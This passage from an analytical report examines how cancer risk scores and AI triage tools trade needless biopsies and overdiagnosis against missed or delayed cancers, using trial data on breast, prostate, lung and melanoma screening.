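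NICE also left open whether a dermatologist should check every lesion that DERM clears. At two hospital trusts, reviewers overturned 40% to 50% of DERM's decisions to discharge a patient. The group that assessed the evidence for NICE estimated that such a review could raise sensitivity from 95% to about 98%. Suppose 1,000 patients join the urgent pathway, 60 of them with cancer, and DERM has a specificity of 70%. It clears 658 patients without cancer and 3 with it. A reviewer who overturns 40% of these decisions returns about 264 patients to the pathway and catches about two of the three cancers, which means well over 100 additional assessments for each cancer caught. The review may still be worthwhile, because most of those assessments would not lead to a biopsy, but it would use up much of the dermatologists' time that DERM was meant to save.

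## Evidence on harm from unnecessary procedures and overdiagnosis

The same calibration error can do much more harm in one organ than in another. Removing a mole unnecessarily leaves a scar, while an unnecessary lung biopsy can put a patient in hospital. Overdiagnosis adds the harm of treating a cancer that needed no treatment.

### Complications and false alarms

Lung biopsies carry the most serious risks. *Population-Based Risk for Complications After Transthoracic Needle Lung Biopsy of a Pulmonary Nodule* (Wiener, Schwartz and colleagues, 2011) examined the records of 15,865 American patients. The lung collapsed in 15% of them, and 6.6% needed a chest tube to re-expand it. At these rates, if inflated risk scores led to biopsies for 100 more people with benign nodules, about 15 would have a collapsed lung and six or seven would need a tube.

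Prostate biopsies more often cause short-lived problems. In *Short term outcomes of prostate biopsy in men tested for cancer by prostate specific antigen*, Rosario, Lane and colleagues (2012) surveyed 1,147 British men after a biopsy through the rectum. About 44% reported pain and 18% fever, though only 7% called the pain a moderate or major problem. A week after the biopsy, a fifth of the men said having another would be a moderate or major problem. Many hospitals now take the samples through the skin, partly to reduce infections, so the fever figure may be too high for current patients.

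The risk of complications from a breast biopsy depends mostly on the type of biopsy. A review by Bruening, Fontanarosa and colleagues (2010) found severe complications in under 1% of needle biopsies and 2% to 10% of open surgical biopsies.

Removing a lymph node can have lasting effects. In melanoma, Lo and colleagues put the complication rate of sentinel lymph node biopsy at 6% to 14%. *The Canadian Breast Cancer Symposium 2025*, a meeting report, describes INSEMA, a randomised trial of node biopsy that enrolled 4,858 patients with early breast cancer and no sign of spread to the nodes. Patients who skipped the biopsy had less arm swelling, less pain and better arm movement. After five years, 91.9% of them were alive without invasive disease, compared with 91.7% of those who had the biopsy. Cancer returned in the armpit slightly more often without it (1.0% against 0.3%).

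A false positive can affect a patient for years even if it causes no physical injury. In *Long-Term Psychosocial Consequences of False-Positive Screening Mammography*, Brodersen and Siersma (2013) followed 454 Danish women with abnormal mammograms and compared them with women with normal results. Six months after learning they did not have cancer, women with false positives reported changes in inner calm and in their values as large as those of women with breast cancer. After three years, they were still worse off than women with normal results. The comparison is fairly convincing because anxiety does not cause abnormal mammograms.

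The share of women who get a false positive depends heavily on the screening programme. Novitski and colleagues cite a false-positive rate of about 2% per screening round in Denmark, and an American study in which half of women would have at least one false positive in ten years of annual mammograms. A Danish woman screened every two years from 50 to 69 has about ten rounds. If each round carried an independent 2% risk, her chance of at least one false positive would be about 18% over twenty years.

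### How researchers estimate overdiagnosis

Since nobody can identify an overdiagnosed patient, researchers estimate how many cancers found in a screened group would never have appeared without screening. But screening also finds cancers early, so a screened group has more diagnoses at first even without overdiagnosis. It has fewer after screening stops, because screening has already found some of the cancers that would have appeared then. *Breast cancer screening and overdiagnosis* (Bulliard, Beau and colleagues, 2021) calls this later deficit the compensatory drop.

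Suppose a programme screens 10,000 women until they are 70, and doctors find 800 breast cancers among them and 650 among 10,000 similar unscreened women. Over the next ten years, doctors find 300 more cancers in the screened women and 435 more in the unscreened women. Researchers who stopped counting at age 70 would report 150 overdiagnosed cancers, but if they continued for the extra ten years, the totals would be 1,100 and 1,085, and they would report 15.

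The percentage also depends on the denominator. Those 15 cancers are 1.4% of the cancers expected without screening, but 3% of screen-detected cancers if screening found 500 of the 800 early cancers.

A randomised trial makes the two groups comparable, but most breast screening trials later offered screening to the control group, which hides the compensatory drop. One trial in Malmö, Sweden, did not offer it to the older women in its control group. Lynge, Beau and colleagues (2020) report in *Breast cancer mortality and overdiagnosis after implementation of population-based screening in Denmark* that the screened women in this trial had 10% more cancers. Most of the excess came from women born between 1908 and 1912, who were screened up to an average age of 76 and had few years left for the difference to shrink.

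Population trends can also be used to estimate overdiagnosis. If diagnoses rise after screening begins but advanced cancers and deaths hardly fall, some of the new diagnoses were probably unnecessary. The estimate requires an assumption about how many cancers would have been diagnosed without screening. A real increase in cancer can look like overdiagnosis, and better treatment can lower deaths even if screening has no effect.

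The third method is to model how tumours grow. Researchers estimate how long a cancer is detectable before it causes symptoms, and combine this with the risk of dying from something else in the meantime. This method does not need an unscreened population, but the result depends on assumptions about growth that nobody can check directly.

### Why the breast cancer estimates disagree

Denmark is an unusually good place to compare methods of estimating overdiagnosis, because Copenhagen and the county of Funen began breast cancer screening in the early 1990s, some 14 to 17 years before most of the country. Yet estimates of overdiagnosis from Danish data range from almost nothing to more than half. *Overdiagnosis in organised mammography screening in Denmark* (Jørgensen, Zahl and Gøtzsche, 2009) compared cancer rates in screened and unscreened areas. *An Economic Approach to Machine Learning in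 Health Policy* (Daysal, Mullainathan and colleagues, 2024) compared rates before and after national screening began, and counted the rise in small tumours as overdiagnosis except where an equal fall in large tumours offset it.

| Study | Estimate | Percentage of |
|---|---|---|
| Bulliard and colleagues (Funen) | 1% | Invasive cancers |
| Lynge and colleagues (both regions) | 2.3% | Cancers expected without screening |
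| Lynge and colleagues, converted | 6–7% | Screen-detected cancers |
| Jørgensen and colleagues, before adjustment | 35% | Cancers expected without screening |
| Daysal and colleagues | 59% | The increase in small tumours |

The low estimates of overdiagnosis come from following the same women for at least eight years after they became too old for screening. In Copenhagen, cancer diagnoses doubled in the first round of screening, then fell to 20% below the expected rate in the first four years after screening ended. The study by Daysal and colleagues covered only women aged 50 to 69, so it missed this drop. To test how much study design matters, researchers analysed the Funen data using the methods of five studies that had reported high overdiagnosis. Bulliard and colleagues report that the estimate rose from 1% to between 13% and 55%.

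This is strong evidence that many high estimates are too high, but it does not establish that the true figure is close to zero. The 95% interval around the 2.3% is −3% to 8%, and 8% would correspond to just over 20% of screen-detected cancers. To allow enough follow-up, the researchers had to use women who were about 60 or older when first invited. These women had at most ten years of screening, so the result may not hold for women who start at 50.

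Ryser, Lange and colleagues (2022), in *Estimation of Breast Cancer Overdiagnosis in a U.S. Breast Screening Cohort*, fitted a model of cancer growth to the records of 35,986 women, who had 645 cancers found by screening and 73 found between screens. The high share found by screening suggests that cancers are detectable long before they cause symptoms, on average 6.6 years before according to the model. Using simulations, Ryser and colleagues estimated that 15.4% of screen-detected cancers would be overdiagnosed in women who have a mammogram every two years from age 50 to 74, with an interval from 9.4% to 26.5%.

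Only 6.1 of those 15.4 percentage points come from cancers that would never grow enough to cause symptoms. The other 9.3 come from growing cancers in women who would die of something else first. This second part increases with age, so the total rises from 11.5% at the first screen to 23.6% at the last.

The split helps explain why a similar model for Stockholm put overdiagnosis at only 0.4%. The Swedish researchers counted only invasive cancers that never progress, leaving out women who would die of other causes. The American model also included ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), abnormal cells confined to the milk ducts, which made up about a fifth of the cancers. Ryser and colleagues suspect that DCIS accounts for most of the overdiagnosis, but they had too few cases to model it separately.

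Novitski and colleagues estimate that about 5% of screen-detected cancers in Denmark are overdiagnosed, close to Lynge and colleagues' estimate of 6% to 7%. The gap between the Danish estimates and the American 15% is smaller than it looks, because the American figure includes screening up to age 74 and the uncertainty ranges overlap. A true overdiagnosis rate of around 10% of screen-detected cancers, including DCIS, would be compatible with both.

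An individual woman's risk of overdiagnosis is small in either case. Medical Xpress' *Breast cancer overdiagnosis may not happen as frequently as previously thought* (2022) reports an editorial's calculation, based on the American estimate, that screening finds cancer in about 7 of every 1,000 women who have a mammogram, and that about 1 of those 7 is overdiagnosed.

### Prostate and lung cancer

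Overdiagnosis is a much larger problem in prostate screening. The European trial ERSPC randomly assigned 162,236 men aged 55 to 69 to be invited for repeated PSA tests or not. After a median of 23 years, deaths from prostate cancer were 13% lower in the screening group and diagnoses were 30% higher (Roobol, de Vos and colleagues, 2025, *European Study of Prostate Cancer Screening*). For every 456 men invited, screening prevented one death from prostate cancer and led to about 12 additional diagnoses.

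Most of those 12 men were probably overdiagnosed, since 23 years is long enough for most dangerous cancers to become apparent. At 16 years, there were 18 additional diagnoses per death prevented. The number has fallen partly because some cancers in the control group have since been diagnosed, and it may fall a little further. Some men in the control group had PSA tests on their own initiative, which would make the trial understate both the benefit and the overdiagnosis.

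The trial also led to many needless biopsies. Only 24% found cancer, according to The ASCO Post's *Extended ERSPC Analysis Demonstrates Long-Term Mortality Benefit of PSA Screening*. Doctors now usually do an MRI first, which spares many men a biopsy.

Estimates of overdiagnosis are even less settled for lung cancer than for breast cancer. *Polygenic risk scores to stratify cancer screening should predict mortality not incidence* (Vickers, Sud and colleagues, 2022) uses a figure of 20 overdiagnosed cancers for every 1,000 people screened with CT, based on a small Danish trial. The much larger American National Lung Screening Trial found an excess of less than 1 per 1,000 after more than 11 years, with 1,701 lung cancers among about 26,700 people offered CT and 1,681 among a similar number offered chest X-rays. The excess had been much larger in that trial's early results. Chance is unlikely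 to explain the whole gap between the two trials, because the Danish trial found 96 lung cancers among about 2,050 people offered CT and 53 among a similar number of controls. One difference is that the Danish controls had no screening, while the American controls had chest X-rays, which may also have found some harmless cancers.

### What treatment costs patients with low-risk disease

The harm of overdiagnosis depends on what doctors do after the diagnosis. In the British ProtecT trial, 1,643 men with localized prostate cancer found by PSA testing agreed to have their treatment assigned at random. *Fifteen-Year Outcomes after Monitoring, Surgery, or Radiotherapy for Prostate Cancer* (Hamdy, Donovan and colleagues, 2023) reports the results.

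| After 15 years | Monitoring | Surgery | Radiotherapy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Died of prostate cancer | 3.1% | 2.2% | 2.9% |
| Cancer had spread | 9.4% | 4.7% | 5.0% |

The differences in deaths could easily be due to chance. In earlier results from the trial, 46% of the men assigned to surgery were using pads for leaking urine six months after joining, compared with 4% of those assigned to monitoring. After six years the figures were 17% and 8%. Surgery exposes an overdiagnosed man to this harm and cannot benefit him. But for other men, monitoring has risks too. It roughly doubled the chance that the cancer would spread, and most of the monitored men eventually had surgery or radiotherapy anyway.

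The American COMET trial addressed a similar question about low-risk DCIS. *The Canadian Breast Cancer Symposium 2025* reports that the trial assigned 957 women to standard surgery or active monitoring. Within two years, 5.9% of the surgery group and 4.2% of the monitoring group had an invasive cancer in the same breast. Most of the monitored women avoided an operation.

Surgeons sometimes find an invasive cancer that the original biopsy missed, while in a monitored woman the same cancer may go unnoticed for years. This difference in detection does not mean that surgery causes cancer or that monitoring prevents it. Thorat (2025), in *COMETgazing*, notes that in an earlier trial, DCIS that became invasive after surgery alone took a median of 4.9 years to do so. Two years is therefore too short to learn how often monitoring fails. Thorat also suggests that some of the hidden invasive cancers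 may be harmless, which longer follow-up could test.

Results from Japan are less reassuring. In the LORETTA trial, women with low-risk DCIS took the drug tamoxifen instead of having surgery. *Imaging Ductal Carcinoma In Situ in the Era of De-Escalation* reports an estimated 9.8% risk of invasive cancer within five years, above the 7% limit the researchers had set in advance. The trial had no surgery group for comparison. Together, the two trials suggest that many women can postpone surgery, but not yet that they can safely do without it.

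### Calibration to the wrong target

Developers train most risk scores on diagnosed cancers, including harmless ones. Suppose a score gives a 10% risk to every man in two groups of 1,000, and doctors find 100 cancers in each group. The score is perfectly calibrated for diagnosed cancer, but 80 of the cancers in the first group would eventually do harm, compared with only 20 in the second. The risk of harmful cancer is therefore 8% in the first group and 2% in the second. A clinic that wants to biopsy men with at least a 5% risk of harmful cancer should biopsy only the first group, but if it relies on the score, it will biopsy both.

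Recalibration would not help, since the predictions already match the diagnoses. The extra biopsies in the second group would add more harmless cancers to the records, and developers might later use those records to build a new score.

Age could produce this pattern in breast screening. Five-year risk rises with age, so a fixed threshold selects mostly older women. Ryser and colleagues estimate that the overdiagnosed share of screen-detected cancers also doubles between ages 50 and 74. Two women with the same accurately predicted risk can therefore have very different expected benefits from finding a cancer.

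Daysal and colleagues tested how much it matters what a risk model is trained to predict. They trained two machine learning models on the same Danish health records, including age, family history, childbirth and 581 variables about past treatment and prescriptions. One model predicted whether screening would find an invasive tumour, and the other whether a mammogram would be abnormal. They then estimated how national screening had affected the women each model scored above the median risk.

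| Target of the model | AUC | Fall in large tumours | Overdiagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invasive tumour | 0.629 | 40% | 32% |
| Abnormal mammogram | 0.625 | 34% | 61% |

The two models' AUCs are almost identical, but the model trained on abnormal mammograms selected women with nearly twice the rate of overdiagnosis than the other model did. Their rate was 61%, no better than the 59% for all women. Recalibrating either model could not have closed the gap, because the same women would still have been above the median.

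The benefits differed less than they appear to in the paper. It reports falls in large tumours of 31% and 16%, but these are only the additional falls compared with women below the median. The table shows the full falls, calculated from the published rates.

The 32% estimate of overdiagnosis is probably too low as well. The published rates imply that 44% of women were above the median for invasive cancer before screening began and 52% afterwards. The women who joined the group were presumably at lower risk than those already in it, so tumour rates in the group would have fallen even without screening. This change in the group exaggerates the fall in large tumours and hides some of the rise in small ones, and both effects lower the estimate.

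The figures for unneeded diagnoses have the same problem. They are 38 per 100,000 women a year above the median and 46 below it, but 59 for all women, which cannot be an average of the other two. The mammogram model's groups do not have this inconsistency. Daysal and colleagues found similar results when they adjusted for age, so the choice of target may still matter a good deal. But the true difference is probably smaller than the gap between 32% and 61%.

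An invasive tumour found at screening is also an imperfect target for a risk score, since some invasive tumours are overdiagnosed. Death from cancer would be a better target, but deaths are rare and take many years to occur. By the time researchers have enough deaths to analyse, treatment may have changed so much that those deaths are a poor guide to who is at risk now.

### Choosing whom to screen by polygenic score

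Vickers and colleagues apply the same reasoning to polygenic scores. Some researchers want to reduce overdiagnosis by screening only people at high genetic risk. Vickers and colleagues argue that this will seldom work, because the scores predict who will be diagnosed with cancer, not who will die of it.

They extend net benefit to include overdiagnosis:

net benefit = deaths prevented − overdiagnosed cancers/w₁ − people screened/w₂

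Here w₁ is the number of overdiagnosed cancers that would do as much harm as one death, and w₂ is the number of people screened whose anxiety, needless biopsies and similar harms would together equal the harm of one death. In their main example, screening 1,000 men prevents 10 deaths and overdiagnoses 40 cancers. They then consider using a score with an AUC of about 0.75 to choose whom to screen. The table uses their values for PSA screening, w₁ = 10 and w₂ = 500.

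| Men screened | Deaths prevented | Overdiagnosed | Net benefit | Net benefit if the score predicts death better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 10 | 40 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Top half | 8 | 32 | 3.8 | 5.3 |
| Top third | 6.7 | 27 | 3.4 | 5.6 |
| Top tenth | 3.3 | 13 | 1.8 | 4.8 |

With the ordinary score, four men are overdiagnosed for each death prevented, however few men are screened. After subtracting this overdiagnosis, each death prevented counts as 1 − 4/10 = 0.6. Screening only the higher-scoring half of the men prevents two fewer deaths, a loss of 2 × 0.6 = 1.2, and spares 500 men the burden of screening, a gain of 500/500 = 1. This is slightly worse than screening everyone.

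The last column describes a marker that predicts death from prostate cancer better than it predicts diagnosis. Vickers and colleagues base it on a single PSA test at age 60. In a study of 1,167 unscreened men, this test had an AUC of 0.90 for death and 0.76 for diagnosis. The third of men with the highest PSA levels had 91% of the deaths but only 70% of the diagnoses. Screening only these men would prevent most of the deaths and avoid almost a third of the overdiagnosis.

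Polygenic scores don't seem to distinguish aggressive cancers from harmless ones yet. Vickers and colleagues cite one score that was about as strongly associated with any prostate cancer diagnosis as with aggressive disease or death from it. Some simulations nevertheless found that screening by polygenic score would greatly reduce overdiagnosis with little loss of benefit. One breast cancer simulation projected up to 70% less overdiagnosis while still saving about 90% as many lives. Vickers and colleagues reply that the study never explained how a score that doesn't separate the two kinds of cancer could do this, and they suspect mathematical errors.

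The claim that such a score cannot improve the ratio of overdiagnosis to deaths prevented seems sound. Whether screening everyone is still better depends on the size of the benefits and harms. In ERSPC's 23-year results, there were about 2.2 deaths prevented and 26 additional diagnoses per 1,000 men invited, which is much less favourable than the example. With the same weights, the net benefit of screening everyone would be 2.2 − 26/10 − 1,000/500 = −2.4. Screening only the top tenth would raise it to about −0.3, but screening nobody would be better.

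Many men now choose active surveillance, so overdiagnosis may do less harm than Vickers and colleagues assumed, and w₁ might be 30 instead of 10. The net benefit of screening everyone would then still be negative, about −0.7, but the net benefit of screening only the top tenth would be slightly positive, 0.2. Even an ordinary polygenic score would be useful, because using it would spare most men the burden of screening. The comparison is rough, since ERSPC counted every man invited, including those never tested.

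Vickers and colleagues also cite the pilot of BARCODE1, a British study that offered biopsies to men with high polygenic scores. Of the 18 men biopsied, 7 had low-grade cancer and none had high-grade cancer. Vickers and colleagues call this very disappointing, but 18 men are too few to support much of a conclusion. In the full study, *Assessment of a Polygenic Risk Score in Screening for Prostate Cancer*, McHugh, Bancroft and colleagues (2025) report cancer in 187 of 468 men. Of those cancers, 103 were of intermediate or higher risk and 84 were low-risk. The score clearly leads doctors to some important cancers, but because the study did not biopsy men with low scores, it cannot show whether the score predicts dangerous cancers better than harmless ones.

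The argument applies only to scores that decide who is screened at all. Vickers and colleagues separately consider scores that set the starting age or the interval between screens, as in WISDOM, and doubt that these would change overdiagnosis much.

### Whether melanoma is an exception

Vickers and colleagues say their findings matter less for cancers in which overdiagnosis is "not an important problem", and give melanoma as an obvious example. They cite a study that developed a melanoma risk model, not a study of overdiagnosis. Research on overdiagnosis strongly suggests that it is an important problem in melanoma. *Trends in histological subtypes of cutaneous melanoma in the Netherlands* cites a review of 28 studies in which estimates of overdiagnosis ranged from 29% to 60% of melanomas.

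The figures are higher still for melanoma in situ, which has not grown below the top layer of the skin. *Overdiagnosis of Melanoma In Situ* (Greco, Di Guardo and colleagues, 2026) cites an Australian estimate that 71% to 76% of these diagnoses in 2021, or about 20,000 cases, were overdiagnoses. First-year treatment and follow-up cost roughly 900 Australian dollars per case. The physical harm is usually modest, but patients may fear the cancer returning as much as those with invasive melanoma do.

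These estimates rely mostly on population trends. In Denmark, diagnoses of melanoma in situ rose by 476% in men and 357% in women between 1999 and 2019, while deaths from melanoma hardly changed. That could also happen if melanoma were becoming more common and early removal were preventing the additional deaths. Two findings make this explanation less likely. A large American screening programme found more thin melanomas without any later fall in thick ones. People with melanoma in situ are also, on average, as old as those with invasive melanoma or older, which is unexpected if melanoma in situ is simply an early stage of invasive melanoma.

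*Melanoma Diagnosis in the Mihm Era* makes a weaker argument. It reports that none of almost 1,000 patients under 44 with very thin melanomas died of melanoma within seven years, and calls this direct evidence of overdiagnosis. But doctors would normally have removed these melanomas, so the survival figures are just as compatible with successful early treatment.

Some of the apparent overdiagnosis is probably misdiagnosis. In a German study that Greco and colleagues describe, eight expert pathologists examined 792 suspicious lesions and agreed unanimously on only 53.5%. For non-invasive melanomas, they agreed unanimously on 10 of 73. A harmless mole diagnosed as melanoma is a false positive, but trend studies cannot distinguish such errors from real melanomas that would never have spread.

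Image classifiers are trained on pathologists' diagnoses. Suppose a classifier correctly predicts a 10% chance that a pathologist will diagnose melanoma, that half of such melanomas are in situ, and that 70% of the in situ melanomas would never cause harm. The chance of a harmful melanoma is then 10% × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 6.5%. A dermatologist who wants to remove lesions with at least a 10% chance of harmful melanoma should therefore use a threshold of about 15%, even though the classifier is perfectly calibrated to pathologists' diagnoses.

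## Evidence on harm from missed and delayed cancers

Evidence on under-treatment is thinner than evidence on needless procedures because missed cancers are harder to trace to a risk score. When a high score leads to a needless biopsy, the biopsy appears in the hospital's records within weeks. A patient whose cancer gets a low score usually goes home, and if doctors find the cancer two years later, perhaps at another hospital, nobody may connect it with the score. Much of the evidence on under-treatment therefore comes from studies of delay that did not involve risk scores.

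### Cancers among people nobody tested

Counting only the patients who had a biopsy can greatly inflate a test's sensitivity. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) illustrates this with an imaging test given to 500 people.

| Imaging result | People | Had a biopsy | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 |
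| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 |

Among the people who had a biopsy, the test flagged 50 of 55 cancers, a sensitivity of 91%. But the 5 missed cancers were found in only 40 biopsies, which suggests about 50 cancers among all 400 people with a normal result. The same reasoning gives about 67 among the 100 people with an abnormal result, so the corrected sensitivity is 67/117, or 57%.

This correction assumes that the 40 people are typical of the 400. If their doctors chose them because something else looked worrying, the other 360 would have fewer cancers than the correction assumes. If those 360 had none, the sensitivity would be 93%, so the same biopsies could come from a test that misses anywhere from 7% to 43% of cancers.

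Chance also affects the corrected sensitivity, because so few people with normal results have a biopsy. Finding two cancers among the 40 would give a corrected sensitivity of 77%, and finding one would give 87%. In Cronin and Vickers' simulations, a screening study of 5,000 people in which a tenth had a biopsy was about as precise as a study of 100 people who all had one. They also re-examined a published study of PSA testing in 6,691 men, 705 of whom had a biopsy. One more cancer among the men under 60 with the lowest PSA levels would have cut the AUC for that age group from 0.86 to 0.78.

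A different error arises when people with low scores get a weaker check than people with high scores, such as a doctor's opinion instead of a biopsy. According to *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, this makes both sensitivity and specificity look too high. *Algorithm based smartphone apps to assess risk of skin cancer in adults*, a review of nine small studies, found this problem in some of them. It also found that clinicians, not app users, had chosen the lesions and taken the photographs.

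An app's measured sensitivity can vary greatly depending on what it is compared with. In *Over-Detection of Melanoma-Suspect Lesions by a CE-Certified Smartphone App*, SkinVision flagged five of the six melanomas that pathologists confirmed, a sensitivity of 83%. Its sensitivity was 41% when the researchers instead compared it with the combined judgement of dermatologists and two other AI systems. Neither figure is a good guide to missed cancers, because the first depends on only six melanomas and the second probably counts many harmless lesions as misses.

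### Ways to find the missed cancers

The most direct remedy is to biopsy a random sample of people with low scores. If 1% of them have cancer, 1,000 biopsies would find about ten cancers, and the other 990 people would undergo a needless procedure that harms some of them. This might be justifiable in a study of moles, but hardly in one of lung nodules.

Researchers can instead match everyone who had a low score against a cancer registry, which records diagnoses from every hospital in a region. This requires no extra procedures and leaves out harmless cancers that are never diagnosed. One year of follow-up is too short for slow-growing cancers to appear, but after ten years many of the diagnoses will be cancers that did not exist when the person was tested. Like insurance claims, a registry may also not show whether a melanoma was the mole that the program assessed. Some cancers will occur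 even if the scores are right, so researchers must compare the observed number with the predicted one.

The makers of DERM, the British triage program, relied partly on a simpler method, watching for patients who came back. *Real-world post-deployment performance of a novel machine learning-based digital health technology* reports that no patient had come back with cancer in a lesion discharged after DERM's assessment. At one hospital trust, patients did return with four lesions that proved cancerous, two of them melanomas, but DERM had either sent those lesions for human review or not assessed them.

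This is mildly reassuring, but a patient who moved away, went to another hospital or had not yet noticed any change would not appear in the count. Anderson, Lo and Guitera (2024) criticised the study in a commentary with the same title. In their *Response*, the DERM team accepted that the criticism was partly correct about attrition bias, the distortion caused by patients dropping out of the data, but argued that it did not substantially undermine their results. They had outcomes for about 8,500 lesions, from 14,500 patients.

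Reports to regulators have a similar weakness, because a doctor can report a cancer missed after a low score only if she knows about the score. Even a well-documented case would not establish miscalibration, because a patient with a correctly estimated 1% risk can still have cancer.

### When doctors treat the sickest patients first

Few studies follow people with low risk scores, so researchers have to estimate the harm of a missed cancer from studies of patients who waited for care. Those studies can make delay look harmless, or even beneficial, because doctors treat very ill patients sooner, and those patients tend to have worse outcomes.

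Suppose 100 patients with aggressive cancer are treated within two weeks, and 40 die. Another 100, with slower-growing cancers, wait eight weeks. Ten of these would have died even with prompt treatment, and the delay kills five more. A researcher who simply compared death rates would find 40% with prompt treatment and 15% with delayed treatment, and would miss the harm from the delay.

Soppe, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic Timing and Ovarian Cancer Survival*, found this pattern in 2,359 women in North Carolina. Compared with women who waited 80 days from their first visit with symptoms to diagnosis, those who waited 10 days had a 29% higher death rate. The rate was 13% higher for those who waited 360 days, though that increase could be due to chance. When the researchers fitted a straight line to the data, the higher rates at short and long waits offset each other, and delay seemed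 to make no difference.

According to *Relationship between time from symptom's onset to diagnosis and prognosis*, Tørring and colleagues found the same U-shape in other cancers (melanoma, breast, prostate and lung), but only among patients with alarming symptoms. *Can we assess Cancer Waiting Time targets with cancer survival*, a study of English patients, still found the U-shape after excluding everyone who died within 90 days, so leaving out the sickest patients does not fully solve the problem.

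An opposite bias makes delay look more harmful than it is. Patients with heart disease or other serious illnesses may wait longer for surgery while doctors check that they are fit for it, and they are more likely to die regardless of the cancer.

### What delay costs in each cancer

*Mortality due to cancer treatment delay* (Hanna, King and colleagues, 2020) combined 34 studies of 1.27 million patients with seven types of cancer. It included only studies that accounted for age, stage, treatment and general health. The risk of death was 6% to 8% higher for each four-week delay before surgery.

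For breast cancer the increase was 8% (95% confidence interval 3% to 13%) for each four weeks of delay, which compounds to 26% over 12 weeks (1.08³ = 1.26). Hanna and colleagues assume 12% mortality among women treated promptly, so a 12-week delay would cause about three extra deaths per 100 women. They warn against applying their results to delays of more than 16 weeks, and the delays for many missed cancers would be longer than that. They also measured delay starting from diagnosis, but a low score delays the diagnosis itself.

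A newer review by Ungvari, Fekete and colleagues (2025), *Quantifying the impact of treatment delays on breast cancer survival outcomes*, found a larger effect. It reports a 12% higher risk of death from any cause and a 20% higher risk of death from breast cancer for each four-week delay. The second figure has weaker support than its five sets of results suggest, because three of them appear to describe the same 3,368 patients, analysed separately for different treatments. Estimates for death from any cause also varied widely between studies, from a 10% decrease to a 59% increase.

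For lung cancer, Hanna and colleagues estimated a 6% increase for each four-week delay, but the interval ran from a 7% decrease to a 19% increase. *Association of Surgical Timing with Outcomes in Early Stage Lung Cancer* cites a study of American veterans with stage I cancer, in which those who had surgery more than 12 weeks after diagnosis had worse survival and more recurrences.

Mullin, Verghese and colleagues (2026), in *Upstaging of screen-detected lung cancers during diagnostic assessment*, followed 390 people in a London screening study whose tumours were at most 3 cm across when they were referred to hospital. By the time treatment began, the tumour stage had risen in 43% of them. These patients had waited slightly longer than the others (a median of 84 days against 72) and had a 68% higher death rate.

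Some of that rise probably came from the way stage was measured rather than from tumour growth. The first stage was based on a CT scan, while the second was usually based on a pathologist's examination of the tumour itself. The stage also fell in 14% of patients, even though tumours rarely shrink without treatment. In 51 of the 165 patients whose stage rose, the pathologist found that the cancer had invaded the lining of the lung. This raises the stage whatever the tumour's size and is hard to see on a scan.

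The study also leaves out the delay that a low score causes. Patients with a Brock score under 10% had another scan after three months, as under the British guideline. Mullin and colleagues began timing at referral, so they did not count any growth during those three months.

Hanna and colleagues did not cover melanoma, and newer studies of it disagree with each other. *Implications of wait times for sentinel node biopsy on melanoma disease progression* (Breeze, Heaton and colleagues, 2026) studied 1,625 patients at an English hospital. Cancer progressed before the biopsy in 7 of the 455 patients who waited more than 90 days, compared with 4 of the 1,170 who waited 90 days or less. Among patients with a positive node, the melanoma deposits were about twice as wide in those who waited longer. But the share of patients with a positive node was similar in both groups, and *Analysis of Time Between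 Skin Lesion and Lymph Node Biopsies* also found no change in that share with waits of up to 90 days.

Survival did not clearly differ at the 90-day cut-off. Breeze and colleagues then searched for the cut-off that best separated the patients treated after 2016, and found 68 days. Five-year survival from melanoma was 97.8% with shorter waits and 91.2% with longer ones. Searching for the best cut-off exaggerates the difference, and only 29 patients in this group died of melanoma. However, an analysis that used no cut-off also linked longer waits to worse survival, so the study is worth repeating at other hospitals. A melanoma that a classifier misses is probably more dangerous than these delays, because it keeps growing, whereas these patients had already had their melanoma cut out.

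Low-grade prostate cancer is the main exception. Hanna and colleagues excluded prostate cancer because they thought delays of a few months were unlikely to increase deaths. *Delayed care for patients with newly diagnosed cancer due to COVID-19* found that most studies of other cancers reported higher mortality after delay, but studies of low-risk prostate cancer did not. If a man's cancer would never have troubled him, a low risk score that prevents its diagnosis benefits him by sparing him years of checks or an operation.

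This does not apply to every prostate cancer that a risk calculator misses. In the ProtecT trial, cancer spread more often in the monitored men, even though they had regular tests and could switch to treatment. Men with undiagnosed cancer have neither the monitoring nor the option of treatment.

### From missed cancers to deaths

Suppose a score underestimates the risk of 1,000 women, who therefore skip a mammogram that a correct estimate would have justified. The harm is

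additional deaths = cancers missed × added risk of death from the delay

For the second term, Hölzel, Schlesinger-Raab and colleagues (2025), in *Prolonged time to breast cancer surgery and the risk of metastasis*, provide a model based on German registry data. It estimates how much a tumour grows during a delay and converts its diameter into a 15-year risk of dying from breast cancer. The calculation needs several assumptions:

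- The mammogram would have found cancer in 5 of the 1,000 women, about the rate for two radiologists without AI in the MASAI trial.
- The tumours would have averaged 14 mm across, the size Hölzel and colleagues give for screening.
- The women find out six months later than they would have done.
- In 85% of them, the tumour has hormone receptors and doubles in volume every 170 days. In the rest it has none and doubles every 72 days.
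- A woman's risk of death depends only on the tumour's type and its size at surgery.

Without a delay, the 15-year risk of death is 11.2%. After a six-month delay, it is 16.7% for tumours with hormone receptors and 27.4% for those without. The weighted average increase is 7.1 percentage points, so the skipped mammograms cause 5 × 0.071 = 0.35 deaths per 1,000 women, or one death for every 2,800 women.

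| Change to the assumptions | Additional deaths per 1,000 women |
|---|---|
| None | 0.35 |
| Delay of 3 months | 0.16 |
| Delay of 12 months | 0.83 |
| 2 cancers per 1,000 instead of 5 | 0.14 |
| No tumour has hormone receptors | 0.81 |
| 15% of the cancers are overdiagnosed | 0.30 |

The length of the delay matters a great deal, and it is the assumption with the least evidence. The 12-month figure is longer than the six months that Hölzel and colleagues modelled. Two cancers per 1,000 may be more realistic for women with low scores, since women advised to wait in WISDOM had 1.7 invasive cancers per 1,000 a year.

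Two comparisons suggest that the result is roughly right. Applying Hanna and colleagues' 8% increase to the same 11.2% risk gives 0.15 deaths for a 12-week delay, close to the 0.16 in the table. The National Cancer Institute's figure of 43 deaths prevented by ten yearly mammograms in 10,000 women equals 0.43 per 1,000 mammograms. The model may still overstate the harm, because women with larger tumours often have more aggressive disease and the model treats all of their extra risk as an effect of size.

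The institute's figures also imply that about 10 women avoid a needless biopsy for every 1,000 mammograms skipped, or roughly 28 for each additional death, not counting overdiagnosis.

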